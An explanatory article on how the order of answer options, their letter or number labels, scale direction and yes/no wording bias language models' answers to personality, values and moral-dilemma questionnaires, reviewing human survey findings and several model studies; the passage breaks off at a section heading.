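# How option order, labels and scale direction affect language models' questionnaire answers

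## How can the layout of a question change a model's answer?

Psychologists, political scientists and AI developers give large language models, the programs behind chatbots, questionnaires normally given to people, such as personality inventories, political surveys, and scales of moral and social values. Some researchers want to describe the model itself and compare its scores with those of the previous version. Others use the model as a stand-in for human respondents. Both groups treat its answers as evidence of opinions or traits, but the answers also depend on the question's layout, including which option comes first, which number or letter labels each option, and whether the scale starts with agreement or disagreement. Survey researchers have documented similar effects in people since the 1940s, and much of the vocabulary for describing these effects in models comes from that work.

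### Putting a questionnaire to a model

An item on a questionnaire may be a question, but in personality and attitude research it is usually a statement, such as "I enjoy meeting new people", followed by options that run from strong disagreement to strong agreement. These are called Likert scales, after Rensis Likert, who outlined the method in the early 1930s. To put an item to a model, the researcher writes a prompt (the text the model receives) containing the statement, the options labeled with numbers or letters, and an instruction to reply with one of those labels.

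Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, used a typical prompt of this sort. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and told them to pick one option and "Only answer with the label." They included this instruction because models left free to reply as they liked rarely gave usable labels. Models generate text partly by chance, so their answers can vary between runs. To account for this, the researchers asked every question 25 times in each layout. They then used a search pattern to extract the labels from the replies.

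A researcher can take the model's answer from the text it generates or from the probabilities it assigns to each label as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The two methods can give different answers because the most likely first token does not always match what the model goes on to write.

In the last step, the researcher converts the labels into a score. On a five-point scale, each answer becomes a number from 1 to 5, and the model's sociability score, for example, is the average over all items about sociability. If agreeing with a statement indicates less of the trait, the researcher reverses the number before averaging, so that a 5 counts as a 1.

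### Four operations called "reversal"

Each option in such a list has a wording, a position and a label, and a researcher can change how these are combined without changing the statement. The table shows one item in its original layout and after four operations. A paper may describe any of these operations as "reversing" the scale or the item.

| | Original | List reversed | Numbers reassigned | List reversed and numbers reassigned | Statement reversed |
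|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | I enjoy meeting new people. | I enjoy meeting new people. | I enjoy meeting new people. | I enjoy meeting new people. | I dislike meeting new people. |
| First line | 1 = Strongly disagree | 5 = Strongly agree | 5 = Strongly disagree | 1 = Strongly agree | 1 = Strongly disagree |
| Second line | 2 = Disagree | 4 = Agree | 4 = Disagree | 2 = Agree | 2 = Disagree |
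| Third line | 3 = Neither | 3 = Neither | 3 = Neither | 3 = Neither | 3 = Neither |
| Fourth line | 4 = Agree | 2 = Disagree | 2 = Agree | 4 = Disagree | 4 = Agree |
| Fifth line | 5 = Strongly agree | 1 = Strongly disagree | 1 = Strongly agree | 5 = Strongly disagree | 5 = Strongly agree |

Reversing the order of the options without changing their numbers means that 5 still stands for strong agreement. Reversing the numbers without changing the order leaves strong disagreement first, but 1 now stands for strong agreement. Doing both puts strong agreement first and numbers the list from 1 upward. This changes an option's position and number together, so if the model's answer shifts, the shift alone doesn't show which change caused it.

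Reversing the statement leaves the list of answers unchanged, but agreeing now counts against sociability. It is the only one of the four operations that changes the content of the question. "I dislike meeting new people" is not the exact opposite of "I enjoy meeting new people", because someone indifferent to strangers could reasonably disagree with both.

Reversing the order of the options is easy to confuse with reversing what the numbers mean. In the example that Rupprecht and colleagues print for their "reversed response order", the list is reversed but "Very important" keeps the number 1. Their written description of the same condition says that 1 changes its meaning from "Very important" to "Not important". A model that always returned "1" would appear perfectly stable in the printed example, but under the written description its answer would move from one end of the scale to the other.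 Readers therefore have to look at the prompts themselves to know what a reported "reversal effect" measures.

An *option-order effect* is a change in the answer caused only by the order of the options. The effect is called *primacy* if the respondent favours options early in the list, regardless of their content, and *recency* if the respondent favours late ones. *Label bias* is a preference for a particular number, letter or symbol, regardless of the option's content or position. Distinguishing it from a preference for a position requires a design that varies labels and positions independently. *Scale direction* is whether a rating scale runs from agree to disagree or the reverse, in the listed order, the numbering or both.

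*Keying* is a property of the statement rather than the list of options. Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less. A *response bias* is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or with one labelled option, whatever the item's content. The best-known response bias is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Shuffling the options cannot expose it, because a respondent who agrees with everything agrees in all of the first four layouts of the table. Reversing the statement can expose it, because that respondent then agrees with both the statement and its reverse.

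### What the same changes do to people

Much of the theory goes back to Krosnick and Alwin's (1987) *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, which builds on the idea of *satisficing*, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. Someone reading options from a card considers the first few with a fresh mind, thinks of reasons in their favour, and may never give the rest the same attention. This predicts primacy, a bias toward the early options. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before it, and only the last is followed by a pause. This predicts recency, a bias toward the late options.

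Krosnick and Alwin tested the first prediction on the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were the most desirable. Honesty was third on the card shown to 905 people, and 66% of them chose it. Another 446 people saw the list in reverse, with honesty eleventh, and 48% chose it. Good manners moved from the top of the card to the bottom, and the share choosing it fell from 26% to 10%, which took it from fifth to eleventh in the overall ranking. The shifts were larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, as the theory predicts. The survey did not assign the two cards purely at random, and the people who saw the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

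Seventeen points is a large shift, and a list of 13 appealing qualities is the kind of question most likely to produce it. The evidence on simpler questions is much broader. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. In each experiment, interviewers read two options in one order to half the sample and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from being read last. About 19% of the experiments showed significant recency, fewer than 2% showed significant primacy, and the rest showed no significant effect. Questions that were harder to understand produced larger shifts.

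Agreement scales behave somewhat differently from lists of qualities, because their options already have an order. *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (Yan, Cernat and Keusch, 2025) reports that people lean towards the start of a rating scale whether they read it or hear it. One explanation is satisficing. Another is anchoring, in which respondents start from the first point and move away from it only until they reach one that seems good enough.

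In a well-cited 2006 study, Nicholls and colleagues asked 292 students to rate statements about their university course on a five-point scale. For one group the scale ran from "definitely agree" on the left to "definitely disagree" on the right, and for the other it was reversed. Jarrett (2006), in *Satisfaction guaranteed!*, reports that students with "definitely agree" on the left gave that answer to 27 per cent more statements. This is a relative increase, for example from 20 statements in a hundred to about 25. When Poncelet (2015), in *Is that Your Final Answer*, gave both versions to the same 20 students, overall satisfaction did not differ significantly, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Nicholls and colleagues attributed their result mainly to a human bias of attention towards the left side of space, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model,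 which receives the options as a string of text.

Most experiments on scale direction have found smaller effects than this. In *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*, Robie, Meade and colleagues (2022) collected ten earlier studies, seven of which reported differences in mean scores. The average difference was between 0.04 and 0.18 standard deviations in six of them and 0.66 in the seventh, which had only 102 participants. They also gave a 60-item personality inventory to 1,198 students, with the options running upwards, downwards, in either direction at random, or in scrambled order, and the mean scores barely differed. This result is relevant because personality inventories are among the questionnaires that researchers most often give to models.

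Studies of large survey panels have had similar results. Yan and colleagues put 15 items to 3,007 members of a Dutch panel and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.567 when the scale began at the high end and 0.551 when it began at the low end, a difference equivalent to about 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first of their two survey waves, they found the effect on seven-point scales but not on five-point scales. In *Investigating direction effects in rating scales with five and seven points*, Höhne, Krebs and Kühnel (2023) reported a similar pattern among 4,676 people in Germany, with no significant shift on five-point scales and significant shifts in two of six comparisons on seven-point scales.

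Still, the effect can be large. In *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, Keusch and Yan (2018) had 502 Austrian web panellists judge logos and advertisements on six-point scales, with ten to twelve attributes in a grid on one screen. For one logo, 68% put "trustworthy" in the "does not apply" half of the scale when that half came first, compared with 32.5% when it came last. The effect was stronger among people who rushed through the survey, but careful respondents showed it too, so satisficing cannot fully explain it.

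Inattention explains part of another large shift toward the top option. In *Did You Misclick?*, Pielot and Callegaro (2024) asked 1,500 people per layout how satisfied they were with an app. When "very satisfied" was at the top of the list, 90% said they were at least somewhat satisfied, compared with 82% when "very dissatisfied" was at the top. In a follow-up about a different product, they asked people who had picked "very dissatisfied" from the top of the list whether they had meant it. About half said no, because they had expected the good option to come first and had misread the label.

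Fewer studies have examined the numbers beside the words. *Ascending vs. descending order of response options*, a Boise State University textbook chapter, describes a 2010 experiment by Hartley and Betts that combined each direction of the words with each direction of the numbers, much as the first four layouts in the table do. Ratings were significantly higher only in the layout with the favourable word and the number 10 both on the left. Putting the favourable word on the left was not enough by itself to raise ratings significantly, so the numbering had some effect. However, Keusch and Yan found no difference between scales numbered 1 to 6 and scales without numbers.

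Among people, a scale-direction effect below a fifth of a standard deviation is ordinary, and a swing of thirty percentage points is exceptional. These figures are a rough benchmark for judging the size of the same effects in models.

### One respondent instead of a thousand

A pollster can show the options in one order to half the sample and in the opposite order to the other half, so that the order effects roughly cancel in the average. Krosnick and Alwin considered a version of this remedy in which each respondent gets a random order. They noted that this turns the order effect into noise in the total but leaves each person's answer distorted. That distortion hardly matters in a survey of a thousand people, because pollsters want to know about the group rather than any one respondent.

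A model is a single respondent, however many answers it gives. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions from every model configuration they tested. The 500 answers from one model resemble 500 interviews with the same person. If a layout raises that model's score by 0.3 points, repeating the question in the same layout only measures the inflated score more precisely.

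People also differ in how easily a layout sways them, and many in any sample hold views firm enough to resist it, so the average shift stays small. Williams and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that a model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of a human population. A layout change that sways a few wavering people may therefore leave a model's answer unchanged, or may change nearly all of its repeated answers.

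Layout effects distort comparisons over time the most. Yan and colleagues advise survey organisations to choose one scale direction and keep it in every wave. This is sound advice for human surveys, because two large samples from the same population should lean towards the start of the scale by about the same amount, so the lean largely cancels out when one year is compared with the next. But two versions of a model are two individuals, and layout may affect each differently. Even with the same questionnaire, they may lean by different amounts or in opposite directions.

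## Is the model drawn to a position, a letter or a verdict?

A model that favours one option may be responding to its place in the list, the letter beside it, or the fact that choosing it means agreeing. Each cause needs a different correction, and two versions of a model could favour an option equally strongly for different reasons. These causes cannot be separated with most prompts, because the first option is usually labelled A and "yes" usually comes before "no".

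### When "A" always comes first

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a person's sex and offers "A. Male" and "B. Female". The model picks A. The researcher swaps the contents to "A. Female" and "B. Male", and the model picks A again. The content did not decide the answer, but the model may favour either the letter A or the first line, since A was on the first line both times. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and repeating the swap would not solve it because both explanations predict the same answers.

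The solution is to vary the letter and the position separately, which gives four layouts instead of two. The table shows how often two hypothetical models, whose choices don't depend on the options' content, would choose the first option in each layout. One model picks A 80% of the time, wherever it appears, and the other picks the first option 80% of the time, whatever its letter.

| Layout | Model that favours A | Model that favours the first line |
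|---|---|---|
| A. Male, then B. Female | 80% | 80% |
| A. Female, then B. Male | 80% | 80% |
| B. Male, then A. Female | 20% | 80% |
| B. Female, then A. Male | 20% | 80% |

The models are indistinguishable in the top two rows but differ clearly in the bottom two. Over all four layouts, the model that favours A picks A 80% of the time and the first line 50% of the time. For the model that favours the first line, these figures are reversed.

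A model may prefer both a letter and a position. Say the letter A adds 20 percentage points to an option's chances and being on the first line adds 10. The model then picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. Over the four layouts, it picks A 70% of the time and the first line 60% of the time. Subtracting 50 from each gives the 20-point effect of the letter and the 10-point effect of the line. A researcher who always printed A first would see only the 80% and could not tell how much of the extra 30 points came from the letter and how much from the line.

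### Measuring the preference for "A"

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used both kinds of design. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and included GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-4. For each question, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one.

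In the main experiment, they shuffled the contents and kept the letters in alphabetical order. They then averaged the probabilities over the shuffles and calculated

A-bias = P(choosing "A") − 1/k,

where k is the number of options. A model that ignored the layout would choose each letter equally often over all the shuffles, so its A-bias would be zero. On a two-option question, a model that chooses A 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3, and one that always chooses A has an A-bias of 0.5. Subtracting 1/k puts longer lists on a comparable footing, since choosing A 50% of the time means no bias with two options but a bias of 0.25 with four.

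All 43 models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, some of which gave the same letter almost every time. Models trained to follow instructions had about as much A-bias as models without that training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which sex the researcher listed first.

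Because A was always on the first line, this experiment measured the combined effect of the letter and the position. A follow-up separated the two effects by randomizing letters and positions independently, as in the four-row table, for five families of openly available models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA). The researchers collected 3,000 sets of probabilities for each model and question, then tested whether the choices were spread evenly across letters and across positions.

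Most questions showed both biases, but letter bias was more common than position bias. Both tended to fall as models grew, and position bias fell more. With 3,000 draws, a statistical test can detect a very small preference, so the number of significant results is a poor measure of the size of the effect. The preference for A was also generally stronger than the preference for the first line, particularly in small models. Human primacy depends on position, but in these models A kept much of its advantage when it was no longer first.

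These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models in the follow-up are several generations old. The design is still the right one for testing whether a new model is drawn to a position, a letter or a verdict.

### How letters, positions and wording interact

The example with 20 and 10 points assumed that the two preferences add up. Brucks and Toubia (2025) tested this assumption in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, using a similarity judgement rather than a questionnaire. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked which of the other two sets was more similar to the first. They drew the sets at random, so a model unaffected by layout should have picked each about half the time.

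They varied five features of the prompt in every combination, which gave 32 prompts for each trio of sets:

- whether the labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
- which of the two candidate sets carried which label
- which of the two came first
- whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

The 180 trios produced 5,760 prompts. GPT-4 chose the candidate listed first 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time. Every combination of label and position appeared equally often, so a preference for the earlier position cannot explain the preference for B.

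But the 63% is an average. GPT-4 chose the earlier set 54% of the time with letters and 73% with symbols. Position mattered much more when the labels were unfamiliar, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced A and B with less common letters. A researcher who removes the letters to avoid letter bias may therefore end up with more position bias.

The wording of the question also changed both preferences. When asked which set was closer, GPT-4 chose the earlier set 70% of the time and B 80% of the time. When asked which was farther, it chose the earlier set 56% of the time and B 69% of the time. If content alone had decided the answers, changing "closer" to "farther" would have reversed each choice. Asking for an explanation weakened both preferences but removed neither. The worst case was the most natural prompt, which labeled the sets A, B and C in order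 and asked which was closer. GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time on that prompt.

Other models showed different biases in the same experiment. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, chose the earlier set 58% of the time, but it chose "%" over "*" as often as B over C, 77% of the time. GPT-4 chose "%" only 54% of the time. The older GPT-3 had less position bias than GPT-4. No single layout was best for every model, so Brucks and Toubia recommend combining answers over all the layouts. When they took the majority answer over the 32 prompts, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 no longer favoured either candidate set.

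They also told GPT-4 that they had randomized the order and labels. In this second study of 64,800 prompts with one word per set, GPT-4 chose the earlier word 64% of the time with the warning, about as often as without it.

### Yes, no and the order they appear in

Sets of countries have no affirmative option, so none of these experiments can show whether a model prefers to agree. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models prefer to agree, using ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most of these models can reason in writing before they answer, and Huang tested them with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Each trial was a separate conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

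The questions present 20 moral dilemmas, many based on historical events. In each, the model judges a course of action, such as helping someone to die. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

Huang first asked for a yes or no answer to two versions of the question that differed by one word, "Do you APPROVE" of the action and "Do you OPPOSE" it. A respondent who treats approving and opposing as opposites will say yes to one as often as they say no to the other, so the two shares of yes answers will add up to 100%. Someone who approves 70% of the time should say yes to "oppose" 30% of the time, and someone completely undecided should say yes to each half the time.

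This gives a simple measure, which Huang calls the apparent contrast:

apparent contrast = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1.

This measure is zero for a consistent respondent, +1 for one who always says yes and −1 for one who always says no. The model's moral view cancels out because it raises one share and lowers the other by the same amount.

A contrast other than zero still has more than one possible cause. If every prompt ends with "yes or no", a model that says no too often may prefer the word "no" or may prefer whichever word comes last. So Huang also printed the answers in the other order, as "no or yes". Crossing the two polarities with the two orders gives four prompts, which Huang ran in 12 different wordings. The contrasts in the two orders then separate the effects:

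contrast with "yes" first = word effect + position effect

contrast with "no" first = word effect − position effect

The word effect is the average of the two contrasts, and the position effect is half the difference between them. A positive word effect favours "yes", and a positive position effect favours the answer printed first.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a contrast of −0.91 when "yes" came first, which means that its two shares of yes answers added up to only 9%. It said no to almost everything, including both halves of the same pair. When "no" came first, the contrast calculated from Huang's figures was −0.48, so the two shares added up to 52%. The average of the two contrasts gives a word effect of −0.70, and half the difference gives a position effect of −0.21. Sonnet 4.5 therefore had a strong preference for "no" and a weaker one for the answer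 printed last. In the usual "yes or no" order, both preferences favored "no".

The exact sizes are less certain than the direction. Huang's software could not read 19% of Sonnet 4.5's replies as a yes or a no, which left complete data for only 43% of the planned sets of four prompts. The missing answers are not a random sample, because the readable share ranged from 56% when the prompt asked about opposing and put "no" first to 98% when the same question put "yes" first.

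### Putting letters in place of "yes" and "no"

Even this design doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the verdict, because in a yes/no question "no" is both. A model that answers "no" too often might be biased toward the word itself, or it might be biased against affirming anything, whatever the wording. The word effect Huang reports is the sum of these two biases.

To separate them, Huang replaced the answer words with neutral labels. Each prompt still asks either whether the model approves or whether it opposes, and tells it to reply with "A" or "B". "A" means yes in half the prompts and no in the other half. The option that means yes comes first in half the prompts. Two polarities, two meanings for the letters and two orders make eight prompts per dilemma.

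The analysis counts an answer that means yes as +1 and one that means no as −1. In the average over all eight prompts, the other influences cancel:

- The moral view cancels because half the prompts ask about approving and half about opposing.
- A preference for A cancels because A means yes in half the prompts and no in the other half.
- A preference for the first option cancels because that option means yes half the time.

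Whatever remains is a preference for the affirmative verdict, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*. Other comparisons among the same eight prompts isolate the other effects. For example, comparing the prompts where A means yes with those where A means no isolates the letter effect.

GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, gave the most striking result. With no reasoning, its apparent contrast on the yes/no questions was only −0.08 (95% interval −0.18 to +0.02), so its two shares of yes answers added up to 92%. That interval is compatible with no bias. The word and position effects were −0.03 and −0.05. But with the letters A and B, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (interval +0.27 to +0.58). It gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, while a consistent respondent in this design would give it exactly half the time.

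Huang estimates that Luna chose the letter meaning yes about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed. These add up to 142%, whereas consistent answers would add up to 100%. Verdict attachment hardly depended on the choice of labels. It was +0.38 with the numbers 1 and 2 and +0.39 with plus and minus signs.

Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.04, with an interval that included zero, but it had a sizeable letter effect of about 0.40 in one direction. These estimates rest on only 11 of the 18 dilemmas, again because of unreadable replies, but they suggest that its many negative answers came from the word "no" rather than a general reluctance to affirm.

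A common check for yes/no bias is to ask each question both ways, always ending with "yes or no", and see whether the answers agree. Sonnet 4.5 fails this check badly, with a contrast of −0.91, while Luna passes. Yet Sonnet 4.5's bias largely disappears when the answer words are changed, and Luna's appears only after that change. Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" would not reveal Luna's bias either, because "yes" is still the affirmative answer in either position.

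### How secure is verdict attachment?

Huang's other results give little support to the idea that Luna had the same attachment in the yes/no prompts but an opposing preference for the word "no" hid it. If the effects simply added up, that preference would have to be about −0.45. When the answer labels were "I do" and "I do not", most of the Claude models favoured the negative phrase, but Luna's label effect had the opposite sign, at +0.29. Luna may instead handle the question differently when it has to translate its answer into a letter, in which case the letter format would have produced some of the attachment.

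The attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. "Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, since a person who sees good reasons on both sides of a dilemma may say yes to both. Huang therefore repeated the experiment on three configurations, replacing the single-word change with a pair of separate questions, one about taking the action and the other about taking the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval now included zero. It fell to similar levels with numbers and with signs. Its word effect on the yes/no questions moved from close to zero to −0.29.

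So the +0.42 describes Luna's answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions with neutral labels, not its answers in general. Sonnet 4.5's bias was more stable, as its apparent contrast went from −0.91 to −0.96 with the rewritten questions.

### Profiles of the ten models

The table gives the main effects for all ten models, with reasoning switched off where Huang tested that setting. Both Gemini models ran only with a high level of reasoning. Because of rounding, the word and position effects do not always add up exactly to the contrast.

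| Model | Apparent contrast | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
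| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (high reasoning) | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high reasoning) | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

The models with the largest contrasts have almost no verdict attachment, and the three with the most attachment have contrasts below 0.1 in size. GPT-5.4 mini is a second model that passes the ordinary check but still leans towards affirming. Its attachment persists with other labels, at +0.22 with numbers and +0.31 with plus and minus signs. Sonnet 5 is less consistent, at +0.25 with numbers but −0.10 with signs, so testing it with a single set of labels would have given a misleading profile.

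Each estimate averages over at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang's simulations suggest that the 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. This matters little for Luna's estimate of +0.42, but the true value for GPT-5.5 could easily be zero, because its estimate is +0.10 and the interval starts at +0.005.

Reasoning changed these profiles but did not reliably remove the biases. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's apparent contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. GPT-5.4 mini's contrast rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's contrast barely moved over its three settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, so reasoning affected Luna in a way that the contrast alone does not show. The settings are also a poor guide to how much a model reasons, since Luna did no reasoning in 60%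 of its trials at low effort.

The models could have had a view of the dilemmas despite these biases. Huang also asked 21 of the configurations to state a decision in their own words, and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions. For each configuration, Huang compared these decisions with ratings of how acceptable each action was, and the median correlation was 0.87. The correlation was equally high for the balanced yes/no answers. However, a correlation shows only that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly. A bias that raised every answer by the same amount would distort an average questionnaire score but leave the correlation unchanged.

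### What each design can identify

The studies vary different things, so they can separate different influences on the answer. In the table, "stance" means the model's view of the content.

| Design | What it identifies | What stays combined |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the contents, keep A first | The total pull towards the first option | Letter and position |
| Vary letters and positions independently | Letter effect and position effect | Stance and any preference for affirming |
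| Reverse the question, keep "yes or no" | The total bias towards yes or no | Word, position and verdict |
| Reverse the question and the printed order | Stance and position effect | Word and verdict |
| Reverse the question, the order and the meaning of neutral labels | Stance, label effect, position effect and verdict attachment | Verdict attachment and any effect of how the question was reversed |

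These designs can also be used with numbered agreement scales. Reversing the list, reassigning the numbers and reversing the statement, in every combination, gives eight layouts that correspond to Huang's eight prompts. The preference for agreeing that remains after averaging over them is acquiescence, separate from any preference for a particular number or line. The effects may differ in size, because Huang's questions forced a choice between two answers to a moral dilemma, whereas a five-point scale has a middle option. A personality statement is also harder to reverse cleanly than a question about approval.

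## Do models favour the first option or the last?

Whether a model favours the first or the last option depends on the model, the prompt and the question. Some studies of opinion and value questions found a strong bias towards the last option, others found a bias towards the first, and a few found hardly any effect. If the options run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, a bias towards the first makes a model seem to agree with more statements than it otherwise would, and a bias towards the last has the opposite effect.

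Most of the studies reverse the list and check how often the model still picks the same answer. A model that chooses by content picks it both times, while a model that favours one end of the list switches to whatever option is now there. Small details of the reversal affect what the result means.

### An early study with an uncertain direction

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested nine models on 271 opinion questions from the American Trends Panel, a regular survey by the Pew Research Center. They asked each question with its options in the usual order and in reverse, and collected 50 answers to each version. The letters stayed in alphabetical order when the options were reversed, so the test measures the combined effect of letter and position.

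For each question, the researchers calculated

change = count of "d" in the reversed version − count of "a" in the original version

and then averaged over the questions. The table shows the averages for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The base version has only learned to continue text, and the chat version has had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The values must be percentages, since another result in the same set is −60, which would be impossible as a count of 50 answers.

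| Size of Llama 2 | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +24.9 | −9.8 |
| 13 billion parameters | +45.8 | −9.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | +5.1 | −0.5 (not significant) |

The base and chat versions have opposite signs, and the largest model of each kind has the smallest value. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (−2.7, not significant) and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (−11.1) also have negative values.

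It is harder to tell which models favoured the start of the list. Tjuatja and colleagues treat a positive value as the human pattern, which they take to be primacy for written surveys, but under their formula a positive value seems to mean recency. On a four-option question, reversing the order moves the original "a" to last place, under the letter "d". A respondent who always took the first option would choose that answer 100% of the time in the original order and 0% of the time in the reversed order, a change of −100.

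According to the appendix, the researchers mapped the reversed answers back to the original order, which allows a third reading. If they did this before applying the formula, "d" would be the option that was originally last and comes first in the reversed version. A respondent who always takes the first option would then score 100 − 100 = 0, and the formula would hardly measure order. Unless this reading is correct, the results are good evidence that base and chat models leaned in opposite directions, but they don't show which leaned towards the start.

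The study also tested whether uncertainty explains the effect. People with firm opinions are harder to sway with question design, so if models behave similarly, their answers should change most on the questions where they vary most between runs. In the base version of Llama 2 13B, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was −0.66, so the largest changes tended to come on the questions the model had answered most consistently. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlation was +0.20. The Llama correlation may be negative because a model that chooses the same letter every time looks certain, but gives a different answer when the options are reversed. Consistent answers to one order of the options are therefore weak evidence of a firm opinion.

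### A recency effect in nine models

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier found that models favoured the last option. They compared how often each model chose the original first option, such as "Very important", when it was listed first and when it was listed last. All nine models chose it more often when it was last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027% and was largest for Llama 3.1 8B.

These increases are relative, so they depend heavily on how rare the answer was at first. Each layout produced up to 1,550 answers per model (62 questions asked 25 times). If an option rose from 15 answers to 319, that would be an increase of 2,027%, or about 20 percentage points. A rise from 600 to 900 would be almost as large in percentage points, but an increase of only 50%. The 2,027% is evidence that Llama 3.1 8B's answers really changed, but it does not mean that the model was hundreds of times more biased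 than the model with the 5% increase.

The cause of these increases is also unclear, because Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversal in two ways. The increases reflect position if each number stayed with its wording, but they could also reflect a preference for a particular number if the researchers reassigned the numbers.

Reversing the list also moved "Don't know" from last to first. Llama 3.1 8B was one of two models that chose "Don't know" or gave an unusable reply more than 30% of the time. If it chose "Don't know" less often once that option came first, some of those answers would have gone to "Very important". That would still be an order effect, but it would come from the position of "Don't know" rather than from "Very important" being last.

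A third problem is that the question in the printed example also lists the options ("very important, rather important, not very important or not important at all") and keeps them in the same order when the answer list is reversed. "Very important" then comes first in the question but last in the list. Isolating the effect of list order would require removing the options from the question or reversing them there as well.

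All nine models leaned the same way, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But they were all tested with the same prompt and the same reversal, so a flaw in either could have pushed them all in one direction. Developers have since replaced these models, and the result may not hold for current ones. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also found that models' answers to a survey of global opinion varied greatly depending on whether the options ran in ascending or descending order.

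### A shift of a fifth of the scale

In their World Values Survey study, Williams and colleagues told Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They collected 500 answers for each question and reversed the options for a random half of them. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the first option in the original order and 1 is the last.

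The groups averaged between 0.44 and about 0.50 in the original order and between 0.25 and 0.27 in the reversed order. The typical difference was about 0.20, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparable difference in the Dutch panel described earlier was 0.016.

This is recency because, across the two orders, the model's answers fell on average nearer the end of the list it read. In the original order, the average answer was about 0.47 of the way down. In the reversed order, it was 0.26 on the original scale, or about 0.74 of the way down the reversed list. The mean of these two positions is 0.60, while a model with no preference for either end would average 0.50.

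Williams and colleagues suspect that the effect is so strong because of the model's size. Their prompt may have contributed to it. The prompt begins with a sample question about carrot cake, with options numbered from "1: Agree strongly" to "4: Strongly disagree", then gives "4: Agree strongly" as an example of a correctly formatted answer. That answer isn't on the list, where 4 is the last option. If the researchers renumbered the reversed lists from the top, a model that copied the "4" would have favoured the last option in both orders on every four-point question.

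The same study also tested OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model trained further on Reddit posts from particular groups. The order effect varied much more among these versions, from 0.13 for conservatives to 0.30 for old people. This variation was enough to change comparisons between groups. The version trained on men's posts scored 0.09 higher than the one trained on liberals' posts in the original order, but 0.02 lower in the reversed order.

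### Primacy in base models

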